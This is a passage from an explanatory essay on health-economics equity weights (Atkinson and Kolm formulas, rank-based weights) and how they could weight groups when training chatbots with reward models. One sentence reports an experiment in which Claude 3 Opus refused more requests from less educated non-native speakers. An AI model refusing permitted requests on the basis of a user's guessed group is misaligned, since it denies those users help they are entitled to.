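Two tests can identify such cases. An option passes the simpler test if it leaves every subgroup at least as healthy as its rival does, and at least one subgroup healthier. The universal reminder passes this test against both no screening and standard screening, so those two options are eliminated.

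The second test, generalised Lorenz dominance, can rank options even when some people lose. For each option, economists line up the population from least to most healthy and add up the health of the bottom 1 per cent, the bottom 2 per cent and so on. If one option's running total is never lower than the other's, and is higher somewhere, that option ranks higher under every rule that favours more health and a more equal spread of any given total. A utilitarian would also accept the result, because the last running total is the population's total health.

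Neither test can rank the two reminders. The targeted one has the higher running total among the least healthy, but the universal one has the higher total once enough healthier people are included. The analysts therefore need a social welfare function to choose between them.

### The Atkinson and Kolm formulas

Both of the functions that Asaria and colleagues use turn a distribution into a single number, the equally distributed equivalent (EDE). This is the level of health that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution. Atkinson's version is

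H_EDE = [Σ f_i × H_i^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

H_i is the health of group i, f_i is the group's share of the population, and Σ means adding up over all the groups. The inequality aversion parameter, ε, sets how strongly the formula favours the worse off. When ε is 0, the EDE is the ordinary average. As ε rises, the EDE falls towards the level of the least healthy group, so very large values approach maximin. (When ε is exactly 1, the last exponent is undefined, and the geometric mean takes the formula's place. Mathematicians call the whole family power means, with exponent p = 1 − ε.)

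The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's version is

H_EDE = −(1/α) × ln[Σ f_i × exp(−α × H_i)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, exp(x) is e raised to the power x, and α has the same role as ε in Atkinson's formula. Values of α close to 0 give the ordinary average.

Suppose that half the population can expect 62 healthy years and the other half 74, an average of 68. With ε = 10.95, the Atkinson EDE is 65.4 years. Someone this averse to inequality would therefore accept an average up to 2.6 years lower if everyone had the same healthy life expectancy. Kolm's formula with α = 0.15 gives an EDE of 65.6 years.

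Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, use the same two groups to show how to choose between policies using the EDE. One policy gives each person in the poorer half one extra year, and the other gives each person in the richer half two. The second policy has the higher average (69 years against 68.5), but with ε = 5.36, the median in their survey, the first has the higher EDE (67.34 against 67.16).

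### From a parameter to a weight

Neither formula mentions an equity weight, but each implies one. To find it, ask how much the EDE rises when a group's health improves slightly. Differentiating Atkinson's formula gives

change in H_EDE per unit of H_i = f_i × (H_EDE / H_i)^ε

The factor f_i appears because a gain of one year for a whole group reaches that share of the population. Dividing by it gives the value of an extra year for one person, (H_EDE / H_i)^ε. Anyone below the EDE has a weight above 1, and anyone above it has a weight below 1. When we divide a poor person's weight by a rich person's, the EDE cancels out:

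Atkinson weight ratio = (H_rich / H_poor)^ε

The same steps with Kolm's formula give a weight of exp(α × (H_EDE − H_i)) for each person, and so

Kolm weight ratio = exp(α × (H_rich − H_poor))

The figures of 62 and 74 years come from England, where they are the quality-adjusted life expectancies of the poorest and richest fifths of the population. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, estimated ε at 10.95 from an online survey of 244 people. Since 74/62 is about 1.19, and 1.19 to the power of 10.95 is about 6.9, a small gain to somebody in the poorest fifth counts roughly seven times as much as the same gain to somebody in the richest. The published figure is 6.95. For Kolm's formula they report an α of 0.15 and a weight of 6.20. (A gap of 12 years with an α of exactly 0.15 would give 6.05, and the difference is due to rounding.)

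In the example with two equal halves, a year for a poorer person has a weight of 1.8 and a year for a richer person 0.26, so most of the seven-to-one ratio comes from discounting the richer half's gains. Describing the weight only as "seven to one" makes it sound like a large bonus for the poor. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but people asked to accept the weight might well react to them differently.

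An ε of 10.95 gives a moderate ratio of weights only because lifetime health is fairly evenly spread, with the richest fifth having 19 per cent more of it than the poorest. If one group had five times as much of something as another, as often happens with income, the same ε would give a ratio of about 45 million. A value of ε elicited for lifetime health therefore cannot simply be applied to another good.

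These ratios are exact only for small gains, because gains change the weights. For large programmes, comparing the EDEs themselves is safer.

### How the weights change the screening decision

With these values, the ranking of the two reminders reverses. Robson and colleagues give the following gains per 100,000 people:

| Measure | Universal reminder | Targeted reminder |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs, unweighted | 4,000 | 3,850 |
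| Atkinson EDE, ε = 10.95 | 3,260 | 3,310 |
| Kolm EDE, α = 0.15 | 3,270 | 3,300 |

The unweighted figures differ slightly from the original study's, which work out at 4,264 and 4,158, but the universal reminder has the higher figure in both. The Kolm row is the easiest to interpret because a programme that gave everyone the same gain would raise the Kolm EDE by exactly that amount. Both reminders raise it by much less than their unweighted gains, so even the targeted one mostly helps people who are already healthier. All three kinds of screening make health more unequal than no screening. The targeted letter makes it less unequal than the standard programme does, partly by helping deprived areas and partly because some healthier groups bear a share of its cost and get little in return.

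The ranking flips at an ε of about 8, or an α of about 0.12. At 62 and 74 years, both give the poorest fifth a weight of a little over 4. Someone who thinks a poor person's extra year is worth three of a rich person's should therefore choose the universal letter, and someone who values it at five should choose the targeted one, and neither needs to know their exact ε. At the English values, the targeted letter's lead in Atkinson EDE is only 50 QALYs per 100,000 people, or about four hours of healthy life per person.

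Changing the assumption about who bears the opportunity costs can matter as much as changing ε. Asaria and colleagues recalculated the EDEs at ε = 7, just below the point where the ranking flips. The universal reminder came out narrowly best when everyone shared the costs equally. The targeted reminder was best when the healthiest subgroup bore all the costs, and standard screening without any letter was best when the least healthy subgroup bore them. The last two assumptions are deliberately extreme, but they show that a careful survey of the public's values is of limited use without knowing who bears the opportunity costs.

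The result also depended on which differences were judged unfair. At ε = 30, the targeted reminder won in every version that treated differences between deprived and affluent areas as unfair, and lost in the others. Judging ethnic differences unfair never changed the result, but the researchers had no data on health by their measure of ethnic mix and assumed that the baseline did not vary with it. An inequality missing from the baseline cannot affect anyone's indirect weight, even if people think it is unjust.

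Reversals like this seem to be uncommon. In a talk on DCEA, Cookson (2024) reported preliminary work suggesting that concern for health inequality usually does not change the verdict on a treatment, but might in some cases justify paying up to 30 per cent more per QALY.

### Relative and absolute inequality

Atkinson's formula depends on the ratios between people's levels of health, and Kolm's depends on the differences. The two formulas give similar weights for the English figures because researchers fitted both to the same survey answers, but the weights diverge when the levels change.

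If everyone in England gained ten healthy years, the poorest fifth would have 72 and the richest 84. The gap would still be 12 years, so the Kolm weight would stay at about 6.2, but the Atkinson weight would fall from 6.9 to 5.4 because 84 is only 17 per cent more than 72. If everyone's healthy years instead rose by 10 per cent, to 68.2 and 81.4, the Atkinson weight would stay at 6.9, but the Kolm weight would rise to about 7.4 because the gap would widen to 13.2 years.

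An analyst therefore has to decide whether inequality stays the same when everyone's health grows by the same proportion. A programme that gives everyone 5 per cent more health adds 3.7 years for the richest fifth and 3.1 for the poorest, and many people would say that this makes inequality worse. Others would find it odd to treat a 12-year gap as equally serious whether people live for 30 years or for 90. Asaria and colleagues calculate both kinds of measure, and in the screening case the same reminder is more equal on both.

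Atkinson's formula also requires a scale on which zero means none of the good, because otherwise the ratio of two levels is meaningless. Years of healthy life meet this requirement, but reward scores have no natural zero.

### Direct and indirect weights

All the weights calculated so far are indirect, so they change when the data on people's health change, as Cookson and colleagues point out. If the poorest fifth rose from 62 years to 65 while the richest stayed at 74, the poorest fifth's weight relative to the richest would drop from 6.9 to 4.1. Even a routine update to the data has some effect. *Synthesized economic evidence on the cost-effectiveness of screening familial hypercholesterolemia*, an analysis of screening for inherited high cholesterol, uses baselines of 63.21 and 75.00 years for the most and least deprived areas, which give a weight of 6.5 with the same ε.

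A direct weight, such as 1.5 for patients from deprived areas, is easier to explain and does not need a baseline. It can also reflect concerns that have little to do with lifetime health, such as how ill someone is now. But it does not adjust as the deprived areas catch up. The health economist Alan Williams, quoted by Bleichrodt, Diecidue and Quiggin (2004) in *Equity weights in the allocation of health care*, feared that equity weights could become "arbitrary and capricious" and be used to fudge results that nobody would accept if they saw the reasoning. As a safeguard, he suggested deriving the weights from a stated general principle, whose implications people could then test against cases.

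Indirect weights are less open to this kind of manipulation because the same parameter, ε, applies to every programme and every group. An official who raises ε to favour a particular hospital also changes the ranking of everything else. The drawback is that the resulting weights can surprise the people who chose the parameter.

The two kinds can also be combined. In the Dutch study, Robson and colleagues let each person's weight depend on income as well as health:

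weight ratio = (ω_poor / ω_rich) × (H_rich / H_poor)^ε

The first factor is a direct weight, ω, which depends on a person's place in the income distribution. The second is the indirect weight from Atkinson's formula. If the poor became as healthy as the rich, the second factor would fall to 1, but the first would still apply. For a chatbot, the first factor could represent disadvantage in life and the second how badly the model serves a group. This would separate the two meanings of "worse off". Speakers of Singaporean English might then have a first factor below 1 and a second factor above 1, and critics could dispute each factor separately.

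### Weights based on rank

The Gini coefficient, the best-known measure of inequality, belongs to a family that ignores the size of the gaps when it assigns weights. In the extended version, a group's weight depends on its position in the queue from least to most healthy and on a parameter γ. For a group with a share a of the population above it and a share b at its own level, the weight of the whole group is

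(a + b)^γ − a^γ

The EDE is the sum of each group's health multiplied by its weight. When γ is 1, each fifth of the population has a weight of 0.2 and the EDE is the plain average. When γ is 2, which corresponds to the ordinary Gini, the weights from the least healthy fifth to the healthiest are 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. The rule with γ = 2 is the same as Buchak's with r(p) = p².

Bleichrodt and colleagues show how rank-dependent weights behave with three groups of equal size that can expect 60, 50 and 40 QALYs and have weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If the top group rises to 65, no weight changes. If the middle group falls to 30, its weight rises to 1/2, and the weight of the group at 40 drops to 1/3 although its own expected QALYs haven't changed. With Atkinson's or Kolm's formula, the ratio between two people's weights depends only on their own health, not on anyone else's.

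As with Buchak's rule, the weights don't depend on the size of the gaps between groups. The ordinary Gini counts a gain to the poorest fifth of England nine times as much as a gain to the richest fifth, however small the gap between them. Bleichrodt and colleagues accept this limitation in return for a simpler model that is easier to estimate and test.

In the English survey, the median answer implied giving up four years for the richest fifth to gain half a year for the poorest. A rank-based function turns this directly into a weight of 8. The Atkinson and Kolm weights from the same answer are only 6.9 and 6.2, because they apply at 62 and 74 years, where the groups are closer together than in the survey's scenarios. Published weights can therefore differ partly because of the formula used rather than what people value.

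Analysts can also measure health inequality with people ranked by income, using the concentration index. Wagstaff (2002), in *Inequality Aversion, Health Inequalities, and Health Achievement*, argues that both this index and the Gini build in a particular set of value judgements, and adds a parameter that lets analysts choose others. The choice of ranking is also a value judgement. A poor person in excellent health gets a high weight if people are ranked by income but a low one if they are ranked by health.

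## How equity weights would change the training target

The equally distributed equivalent, which health economists use to rank screening programmes, can rank AI systems in the same way. Suppose a developer can measure how well a chatbot serves each group, on a scale where a point means the same for everyone. (Whether preference data can provide such a scale is a separate problem.) Group A makes up 80 per cent of users and group B 20 per cent. Utility is task success, the percentage of tasks that a group's members complete with the chatbot's help. The developer has three candidate policies, each of which answers everybody in a single style:

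| Policy | Group A | Group B | EDE, ε = 0 | EDE, ε = 1 | EDE, ε = 2 | EDE, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 40 | 72.0 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 56.6 |
| Q | 76 | 50 | 70.8 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| R | 66 | 64 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 65.6 |

Someone who gives the worse off no extra weight chooses P. Q becomes the best choice when ε reaches about 0.85, and R when it reaches about 4.6, so two people who disagreed about whether ε should be 1 or 4 would both choose Q.

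### From a welfare function to training weights

Developers rarely have finished policies to choose from. They improve one policy in many small steps, and at each step they need to know how much a small gain for each group is worth. Maximising the Atkinson EDE is equivalent to maximising

W = Σ f_i × u_i^(1−ε) / (1 − ε)

where f_i is a group's share of the population and u_i is its expected utility under the current policy. (When ε is 1, the logarithm of u_i replaces the fraction.) A small change in the policy then changes W by

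change in W = Σ f_i × u_i^(−ε) × (change in u_i)

The training weight on each group is its population share times u^(−ε). *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the same rule for any smooth welfare function. The rule multiplies the gradient of each expected return by the derivative of welfare with respect to that return.

Under policy P with ε = 1, the weights are 0.8/80 = 0.010 for group A and 0.2/40 = 0.005 for group B. Each member of group B counts twice as much as each member of group A, but group A still has two-thirds of the total weight because it is four times as large. Group B's share of the total depends on both ε and the current policy:

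| ε | Under P | Under Q | Under R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 28% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 37% | 21% |
| 5 | 89% | 67% | 23% |

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* gives every party the same weight instead of weighting by population share, and describes this as a normative choice. In the example, equal group weights would make each member of group B count four times as much as each member of group A even with no aversion to inequality (ε = 0). R would then win with 65 points, against 63 for Q and 60 for P. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, points out that with population shares, total welfare stays the same if a group splits into equally well-served subgroups. With equal weights per group, the split would give the group's members more influence.

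### When fixed weights are enough

A fixed weight can often select the same policy. If each member of group B counts m times as much as each member of group A, the developer maximises 0.8 × u_A + 0.2 × m × u_B. P wins when m is below 1.6, Q when it is between 1.6 and about 2.9, and R when it is higher. A weight of 2 selects Q, as does an ε of 1 or 2, but a weight of 1.5 still selects P, the same policy as equal weighting.

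A fixed weight can select Q because Q is better than any mixture of P and R. If Q gave group B only 46, its EDE at ε = 2 would still be the highest of the three, at 67.2, but no fixed weight would select it. It would beat P only if m were above 2.7, and R only if m were below 2.2. A developer who can randomise does not need this weaker Q, because using P's style for five answers in seven and R's style for the other two gives group A 76 and group B 46.9.

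When a developer can mix policies like this, the set of achievable results is convex, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. A policy is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) proves that any such policy in a convex set maximises some fixed weighted sum of the parties' utilities. The policy with the highest Atkinson EDE is Pareto optimal, so some fixed weights select it too. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this result can fail for deterministic policies, which always respond the same way to a given situation. Language models usually sample their responses, so the convex case is a reasonable approximation for them.

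Even so, fixed weights may not single out one policy. With mixing allowed and ε = 1, the best choice in the example uses Q's style four times in five and P's style one time in five, which gives the groups 76.8 and 48. The matching fixed weight is 76.8/48 = 1.6, and at that weight P, Q and all their mixtures tie. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model would break the tie. A harder problem is that the developer can't calculate the matching weight without knowing how well the best policy serves each group. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) imagine engineers at a delivery company who guess at the weights. They raise the reward for serving neglected places and find that the system now neglects others.

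Fixed weights also stay the same when the gap closes. Suppose better training data bring both groups to 70, and the developer can then raise each member of group B by 10 points while lowering each member of group A by 5. With a fixed weight of 2.5, the gain is worth 0.2 × 2.5 × 10 = 5 and the loss 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the developer would make the change and leave group B 15 points ahead. Atkinson weights per person are equal when both groups are at 70, whatever the value of ε, so the gain is worth only 2 against a loss of 4, and the developer would refuse.

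*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) excludes fixed personal weights from its class of welfare functions because they violate impartiality. But someone who wants the weight to depend on poverty rather than poor service might accept that violation.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that maximising total welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum is equivalent to giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. If the developer in the example guaranteed group B at least 48, the best mixture would again give group A 76.8 and group B 48, and group B's total weight would rise from 0.20 to 0.32. If the best unweighted policy already meets the minimum, group B gets no extra weight, however far ahead group A is.

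### How much the weights change behaviour

A weight can change which policy ranks first and still have little effect on what the chatbot writes. Suppose the starting model uses the three styles equally often, and ten points of task success count as one point of reward. As before, β divides the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. (Some papers define β the other way round.) The trained policy then uses each style with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward), which gives these figures when the weights are rescaled to average one per person:

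| β | Weight on group B | Use of P | Use of Q | Use of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 41% | 37% | 22% |
| 1 | 2 | 34% | 36% | 30% |
| 10 | 1 | 77% | 23% | under 1% |
| 10 | 2 | 31% | 61% | 8% |

Doubling group B's weight makes only a modest difference when β is 1, because the penalty is strong, but it makes Q the most common style when β is 10. Without rescaling, larger weights would also increase the total reward, which has the same effect as raising β. Raw Atkinson weights of 0.010 and 0.005 would have the opposite effect, because they are so small that the penalty would overwhelm the rewards.

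### Four places to apply a weight

A developer can apply a weight when deciding whom to ask, when fitting a reward model to their answers, when adding up the groups' rewards, or by applying a concave function to each group's expected reward. (A concave function rises more slowly at higher levels, so a gain counts for less when a group is already well served.)

Recruiting more annotators from group B, which seems the simplest option, would put more weight on the group's votes rather than on its gains. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a pooled reward model affects people's welfare exactly as if the system picked an annotator at random for each question and followed that person's choice, so whoever recruits the annotators is already weighting votes. Suppose everyone chooses reliably, group A prefers P to Q and Q to R, and group B has the opposite order. P gets the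 highest reward if group B supplies fewer than half the annotators, and R does if it supplies more. Q, the compromise, always wins exactly half its comparisons and never comes first. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* gives a similar example with two equal groups, where pooled choices cannot identify the compromise but separate rewards for each group can.

Asking more people can still make a group's reward more accurate. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who can afford true preference labels for only some comparisons and lets a model guess the rest. Their method repeatedly picks the comparison with the largest gain in welfare, which is approximately

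expected gain in accuracy × fixed weight × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

"Accuracy" measures how well the data represent one person's preferences, and ρ corresponds to 1 − ε. The researchers tested the method on simulated people, with labels for 20 per cent of comparisons. Doubling the fixed weight on a chosen tenth of the people raised that tenth's accuracy by 9 to 10 points, but took up more than a third of the labelling budget and left less for everyone else. Also lowering ρ from 1 to −5 restored 1.2 to 1.5 points to the worst-represented tenth, because the chosen people's weights fell as their labels came in.

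The gain was small although ρ = −5 is equivalent to an ε of 6. In one collection, accuracy before any labels was 0.77 for the worst-represented tenth and 0.82 on average. After the formula adds 0.5 to both, the worst-represented tenth gets only about 1.25 times the average weight. A large ε can therefore have little effect when people's scores are close together or when the formula adds a constant to them.

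**The loss on people's labels.** Multiplying the loss on each of group B's labels by four has the same effect, on average, as collecting four times as many labels from the group, except that it adds no information and gives any mistakes four times the weight. The weight changes the result only if the groups' reward models share parameters, because multiplying a separate model's loss by a constant does not change which reward fits best.

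Some methods apply a curved function to each group's loss. Cousins shows that this is generally not equivalent to applying a curved function to each group's utility, except when the rule is a plain average or depends only on the worst-off group. Suppose two groups have success rates of 99 and 97 per cent. Applying equity weights to these rates with ε = 1 gives each member of the worse-served group 1.02 times as much weight as each member of the other. Minimising the average of the squared failure rates, which are 1 and 3 per cent, would instead give each of them three times as much.

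**The sum of group rewards.** Weighting each group's reward in the sum is the closest counterpart to a direct equity weight in health economics. It requires a separate reward for each group, and it can find the compromise that pooled votes miss. With a weight of 2 on each member of group B, Q scores 80.8, compared with 80.0 for P and 78.4 for R. Developers who have already trained the best policy for each reward separately can also change the weights without retraining. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) describes a known shortcut for this, which raises each policy's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplies them together to get the policy for the weighted sum.

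**A concave function of expected rewards** gives the Atkinson training weights, which change as the policy changes. Developers can still use tools built for weighted sums. Xiong and Singh set a target for the power mean of the expected rewards, find the best policy for a weighted sum, and measure how far its results fall short. They then point the weights towards the nearest results that would meet the target, and repeat. Seven rounds were enough in their experiments, which balanced qualities such as harmlessness and humour rather than groups of people. *APPA* also adjusts its weights during training, but it uses a moving average of each group's past rewards, so the weights respond to improvements with a delay.

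Of the four, only the concave function of expected rewards maximises the EDE of the groups' expected utilities without the developer having to find the right weights in advance. A weighted sum is simpler and easier to explain, and would be adequate for a developer willing to revise the weights periodically.

### Judging each response or the average

A developer can also apply a concave function to each response before averaging, which can change the result. Suppose the two groups are now the same size, and one policy alternates between two responses, one worth 90 to group A and 30 to group B, and the other worth 30 to A and 90 to B. Each group can expect 60, so the EDE of the expectations is 60. But with ε = 1, each response has an EDE of √(90 × 30), or about 52. A policy that always gives a response worth 55 to both groups has an EDE of 55 either way, so the developer would prefer it when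 judging responses one at a time but not when judging expectations.

The order makes no difference with a plain or weighted sum. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) explain in *It's a matter of timescale* that this holds for every linear rule but not for non-linear ones. With a concave welfare function, judging a policy's outcomes one at a time never gives it a higher score than judging its expected outcomes. In this example, the alternating policy loses the first comparison at any ε above about 0.6.

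Researchers disagree about whether to judge the fairness of each outcome before averaging or to judge expected returns. Fan and colleagues judge each outcome, because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair every time and evens out only on average. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) favours judging expected returns and argues that maximising average welfare cannot guarantee fairness. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) transforms each response's scores before adding them, so that improving a very low score counts for more, but the scores are for qualities such as helpfulness rather than for groups.

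The choice between judging each response and judging expectations is the one that divided Harsanyi and Parfit. Judging each response violates ex ante Pareto, because alternating between the two lopsided responses ranks lower even though it gives both groups better prospects. If we judge expectations instead, the moral ranking violates the independence axiom, since the two lopsided responses are equally good but a coin toss between them is better than either. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) defends the ex ante view and derives a linear rule, which avoids the conflict but gives no extra weight to people for being badly off.

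Whether to judge expectations or outcomes should partly depend on what the averages cover. Mertens and colleagues contrast a company that processes many videos every day, for which average performance matters, with a patient who will have a treatment only once. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day will receive many good and bad answers, and can reasonably care about the average. Someone appealing against a refused benefit may ask only once. If everybody asked once, half of each group would get 90 and half would get 30. The groups would be exactly equal, but the EDE across individuals would be 52, so judging only group expectations would hide the inequality between individuals. There is a good case for judging outcomes when a decision is made once and the stakes are high, although Otsuka and Voorhoeve would object where only one person's prospects are involved.

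The order also affects how hard training is. For a single response, the developer can use the EDE of the groups' rewards as an ordinary reward. For a long series of actions, the best choice may depend on who has already benefited, as when an assistant buys desserts for a household whose members have different tastes. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising the average of Nash welfare (the geometric mean, or ε = 1) over whole sequences is computationally intractable in general, even to approximate arbitrarily closely. Maximising the Nash welfare of expected rewards is much easier.

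### When personalised responses remove the conflict

P, Q and R all give everyone the same style of answer. A chatbot that could tell which style suited each user might answer group A in P's style and group B in R's, which would give them 80 and 64. Compared with each of the three policies, neither group would do worse and at least one would do better, so this option ranks above all three at every ε. Equity weights would make no difference here, because when each answer affects only the person who receives it, the weighted total splits into a separate term for each group, and multiplying a term by a positive number does not change which answer maximises it.

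Personalisation burdens users if the chatbot has to ask questions before it answers. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) analyses whether to ask, using a social welfare function with a parameter for inequality aversion. Suppose that asking lowers every user's score by the same number of points. In the example, personalising is still worthwhile if this loss is below 4.8 points at ε = 0, or below about 6.6 at ε = 1, so concern for the worse off increases the value of asking. Guessing a user's group instead can be harmful, as in the biography experiment where Claude 3 Opus refused more requests from less educated non-native speakers.

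Groups can still compete for shared model capacity, data and computing time. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that accuracy is a scarce resource when a limited model cannot be right about everyone. The model that Ding and colleagues use tailors its predictions to each person, but all the simulated people share one budget for labels. Suppose the personalised chatbot gives the groups 80 and 64, and the developer can afford either data that would raise group A to 84 or data that would raise group B to 72. Group A's data would add more to the average, 3.2 points against 1.6, and group B's data would give the higher EDE only if ε is above about 3.7. In this case, an equity weight would determine whose data the developer buys rather than how the chatbot answers any particular question.

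Some rules also have to be the same for everyone. A public notice has one text, and a company may want one policy on which medical questions its chatbot will answer, since users could otherwise get around a refusal by claiming to belong to another group. If different groups benefit from different versions of a rule, someone still has to weigh one group's gains against another's.

Personalisation cannot settle conflicts over effects on third parties either. If a system helps to allocate kidneys or donated food, giving each user the answer they prefer does not determine who receives the kidney or the food. Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed people's choices about kidney allocation, food donation, moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and chatbot responses. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mostly about how strongly to favour an option, while in the other two they often disagreed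 about which option was better. Changing the weights on people's preferences cannot change the choice when everyone prefers the same option, so equity weights matter most for shared decisions on which groups want different things.

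## What preference data can reveal about who is worse off

The calculations for policies P, Q and R assumed that a point of utility means the same thing for both groups. That is reasonable for task success. But reward models infer their scores from choices, and a choice does not show whether the person making it is better or worse off than someone else. Whether equity weights make sense for such scores depends on which comparisons between people the data can support.

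### Which comparisons each rule needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison. A level comparison is a claim that Ann is at least as well off with one response as Bob is with another. A unit comparison is a claim that Bob gains, say, twice as much from a change as Ann loses. A zero comparison is a claim about whether somebody is above or below a fixed point that has the same meaning for everyone.

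Amartya Sen turned these distinctions into a test for welfare functions. If two sets of numbers differ only in ways that carry no information, a function has to rank the options identically for both. Similarly, a claim that one city is twice as warm as another may be true in Celsius and false in Fahrenheit, because its truth depends on the choice of scale as well as the weather.

The theorems that follow from this test assume at least three options and build on conditions that Kenneth Arrow set out in 1951. The function must rank the options whatever people's utilities are. Its ranking of two options may depend only on people's utilities in those two. If everyone is better off with one option, that option must rank higher, and no single person may dictate the result. Arrow proved that no function can meet all four conditions using only each person's own ranking. Sen proved in 1970 that knowing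 how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not help if those strengths can't be compared between people. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) explains that measuring the strength of one person's preference requires a comparison with a third option, which Arrow's second condition excludes.

Richer information makes more rules possible:

| What is comparable between people | What remains arbitrary | Rules it supports |
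|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each person's unit and zero | None |
| Gains and losses | Each person's zero | Sums, with or without fixed weights |
| Levels only | Any stretching of the scale, if it is the same for everyone | Maximin and other rules that look at one position |
| Levels, gains and losses | One shared unit and one shared zero | Sums, maximin and weights based on rank |
| All of these and a common zero | One shared unit | All of these and the power means |

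D'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that when only gains and losses can be compared across people, the only rules left are weighted sums. If the rule must also treat everyone alike, a condition called anonymity, the weights are equal. A direct weight of 1.5 for a deprived group therefore requires no information about anyone's level of utility. A developer can use income data to identify who is deprived and preference data only to measure gains.

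When only utility levels can be compared across people, a function that satisfies anonymity must judge each option by a single position in the distribution, such as the median or the worst-off person. Hammond and Strasnick showed in the 1970s that adding one mild condition, that people with lower utility count at least as much as people with higher utility, makes that position the worst-off and so leads to maximin.

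Roberts shows how much comparable utility levels and differences leave out, even though economists often regard the two together as rich information. Suppose that for two people, utilities of (10, 10) are exactly as good as (8, 14). Halving or doubling everyone's utilities and then shifting them all by the same amount preserves this information, so (10, 10) must also be as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18). In each case the worse-off person's utility counts twice as much as the other's, whether the gap is 3 points or 12. Rank-based weights like Buchak's or the Gini's meet this requirement, but a rule that gives the worse-off person more weight as the gap grows does not.

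The Atkinson formula is usable only if utilities share a common zero. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) list the aggregation rules that each kind of utility information supports. Given anonymity, some technical conditions and utilities above zero, a common zero allows the whole power-mean family. Without it, their list contains only the sum, the minimum and the maximum. This shorter list is correct only if people unaffected by a choice may not influence it, a condition that excludes rank-based weights. On a scale with a common zero of this kind, it makes sense to say that one person is twice as well off as another. Nebel (2024) describes such a scale as the strongest on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare.

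### What happens to the weights when the zero moves

Bradley–Terry scores fall well short of that standard, because they have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every score changes no predicted choice. It also leaves the trained policy as it was, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to one. The weights do change. If group A scores 80 and group B scores 40, the English public's ε of 10.95 gives a member of group B a weight of

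(80/40)^10.95 ≈ 1,980

relative to a member of group A. After the addition of 100, the weight is

(180/140)^10.95 ≈ 16

Subtracting 30 instead would give a ratio of about 45 million, and subtracting 40 or more would leave the formula undefined. No experiment with the same annotators and question format could show which of these weights is right.

Kolm's formula avoids this problem because it uses the difference of 40 points, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to both scores. With α = 0.15, the relative weight is exp(0.15 × 40), or about 400. But if the same scores are written in tens, they become 8 and 4, and the weight falls to exp(0.15 × 4), or about 1.8. So a value of α that people chose while thinking about years of health has no meaning for reward points until somebody decides how many points a year is worth. Atkinson's formula gives the same weight in either unit, because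 8 and 4 have the same ratio as 80 and 40, but its weight changes when the same amount is added to both scores.

Shifting every group's scores by the same constant causes less trouble than shifting each group's scores by a different one. A developer who fits a separate reward model for each group gets a separate arbitrary constant for each, and then even maximin fails. Each entry in the table below is the lower of the two groups' scores after a constant is added to group B's scores for the three policies.

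| Added to group B | P | Q | R | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 64 | R |
| 30 | 70 | 76 | 66 | Q |
| 50 | 80 | 76 | 66 | P |

Every row fits group B's choices equally well, but maximin can pick any of the three policies, depending on the row. A weighted sum picks the same policy in every row because the constant adds the same amount to each policy's total. Developers often set each reward model's average score to zero, which makes the numbers look comparable but only replaces one arbitrary constant with another.

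Adding up benefits across groups requires a common unit of benefit. Bradley–Terry scores instead measure how consistently readers choose one answer over another, with a one-point lead always meaning a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. Suppose a clearer answer helps strong and weak readers equally, but weak readers notice the improvement less reliably because they find long texts tiring to compare. If strong readers choose the clearer answer 88 per cent of the time and weak readers 73 per cent, the fitted scores will show a gain of two points for strong readers and one for weak readers. An equity weight of 2 on weak readers' gains would then only correct this measurement error.

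Pooling the groups' choices introduces another bias. Aouad and colleagues show that when utilities are linear in a response's features and the differences between paired responses are normally distributed, the standard fit recovers an average of people's utilities, weighted by the average variance of each person's choices. That variance is 0.25 for a choice equally likely to go either way and about 0.01 for one that goes the same way 99 times in 100, so a unit of utility gets less weight when the person has strong preferences. Ordinary reward models thus already contain weights that nobody chose, and people who care a great deal about an answer are the most likely to be disadvantaged by them.

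### Weights also depend on what the scale measures

Health economists have a natural zero and still face a version of this problem. Skarda, Lomas and Cookson (2026), in *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy*, measured lifetime health in the most and least deprived fifths of English neighbourhoods in three ways, using the same national survey of 7,280 people and the same death rates. They then calculated the Atkinson weight for the most deprived fifth relative to the least deprived:

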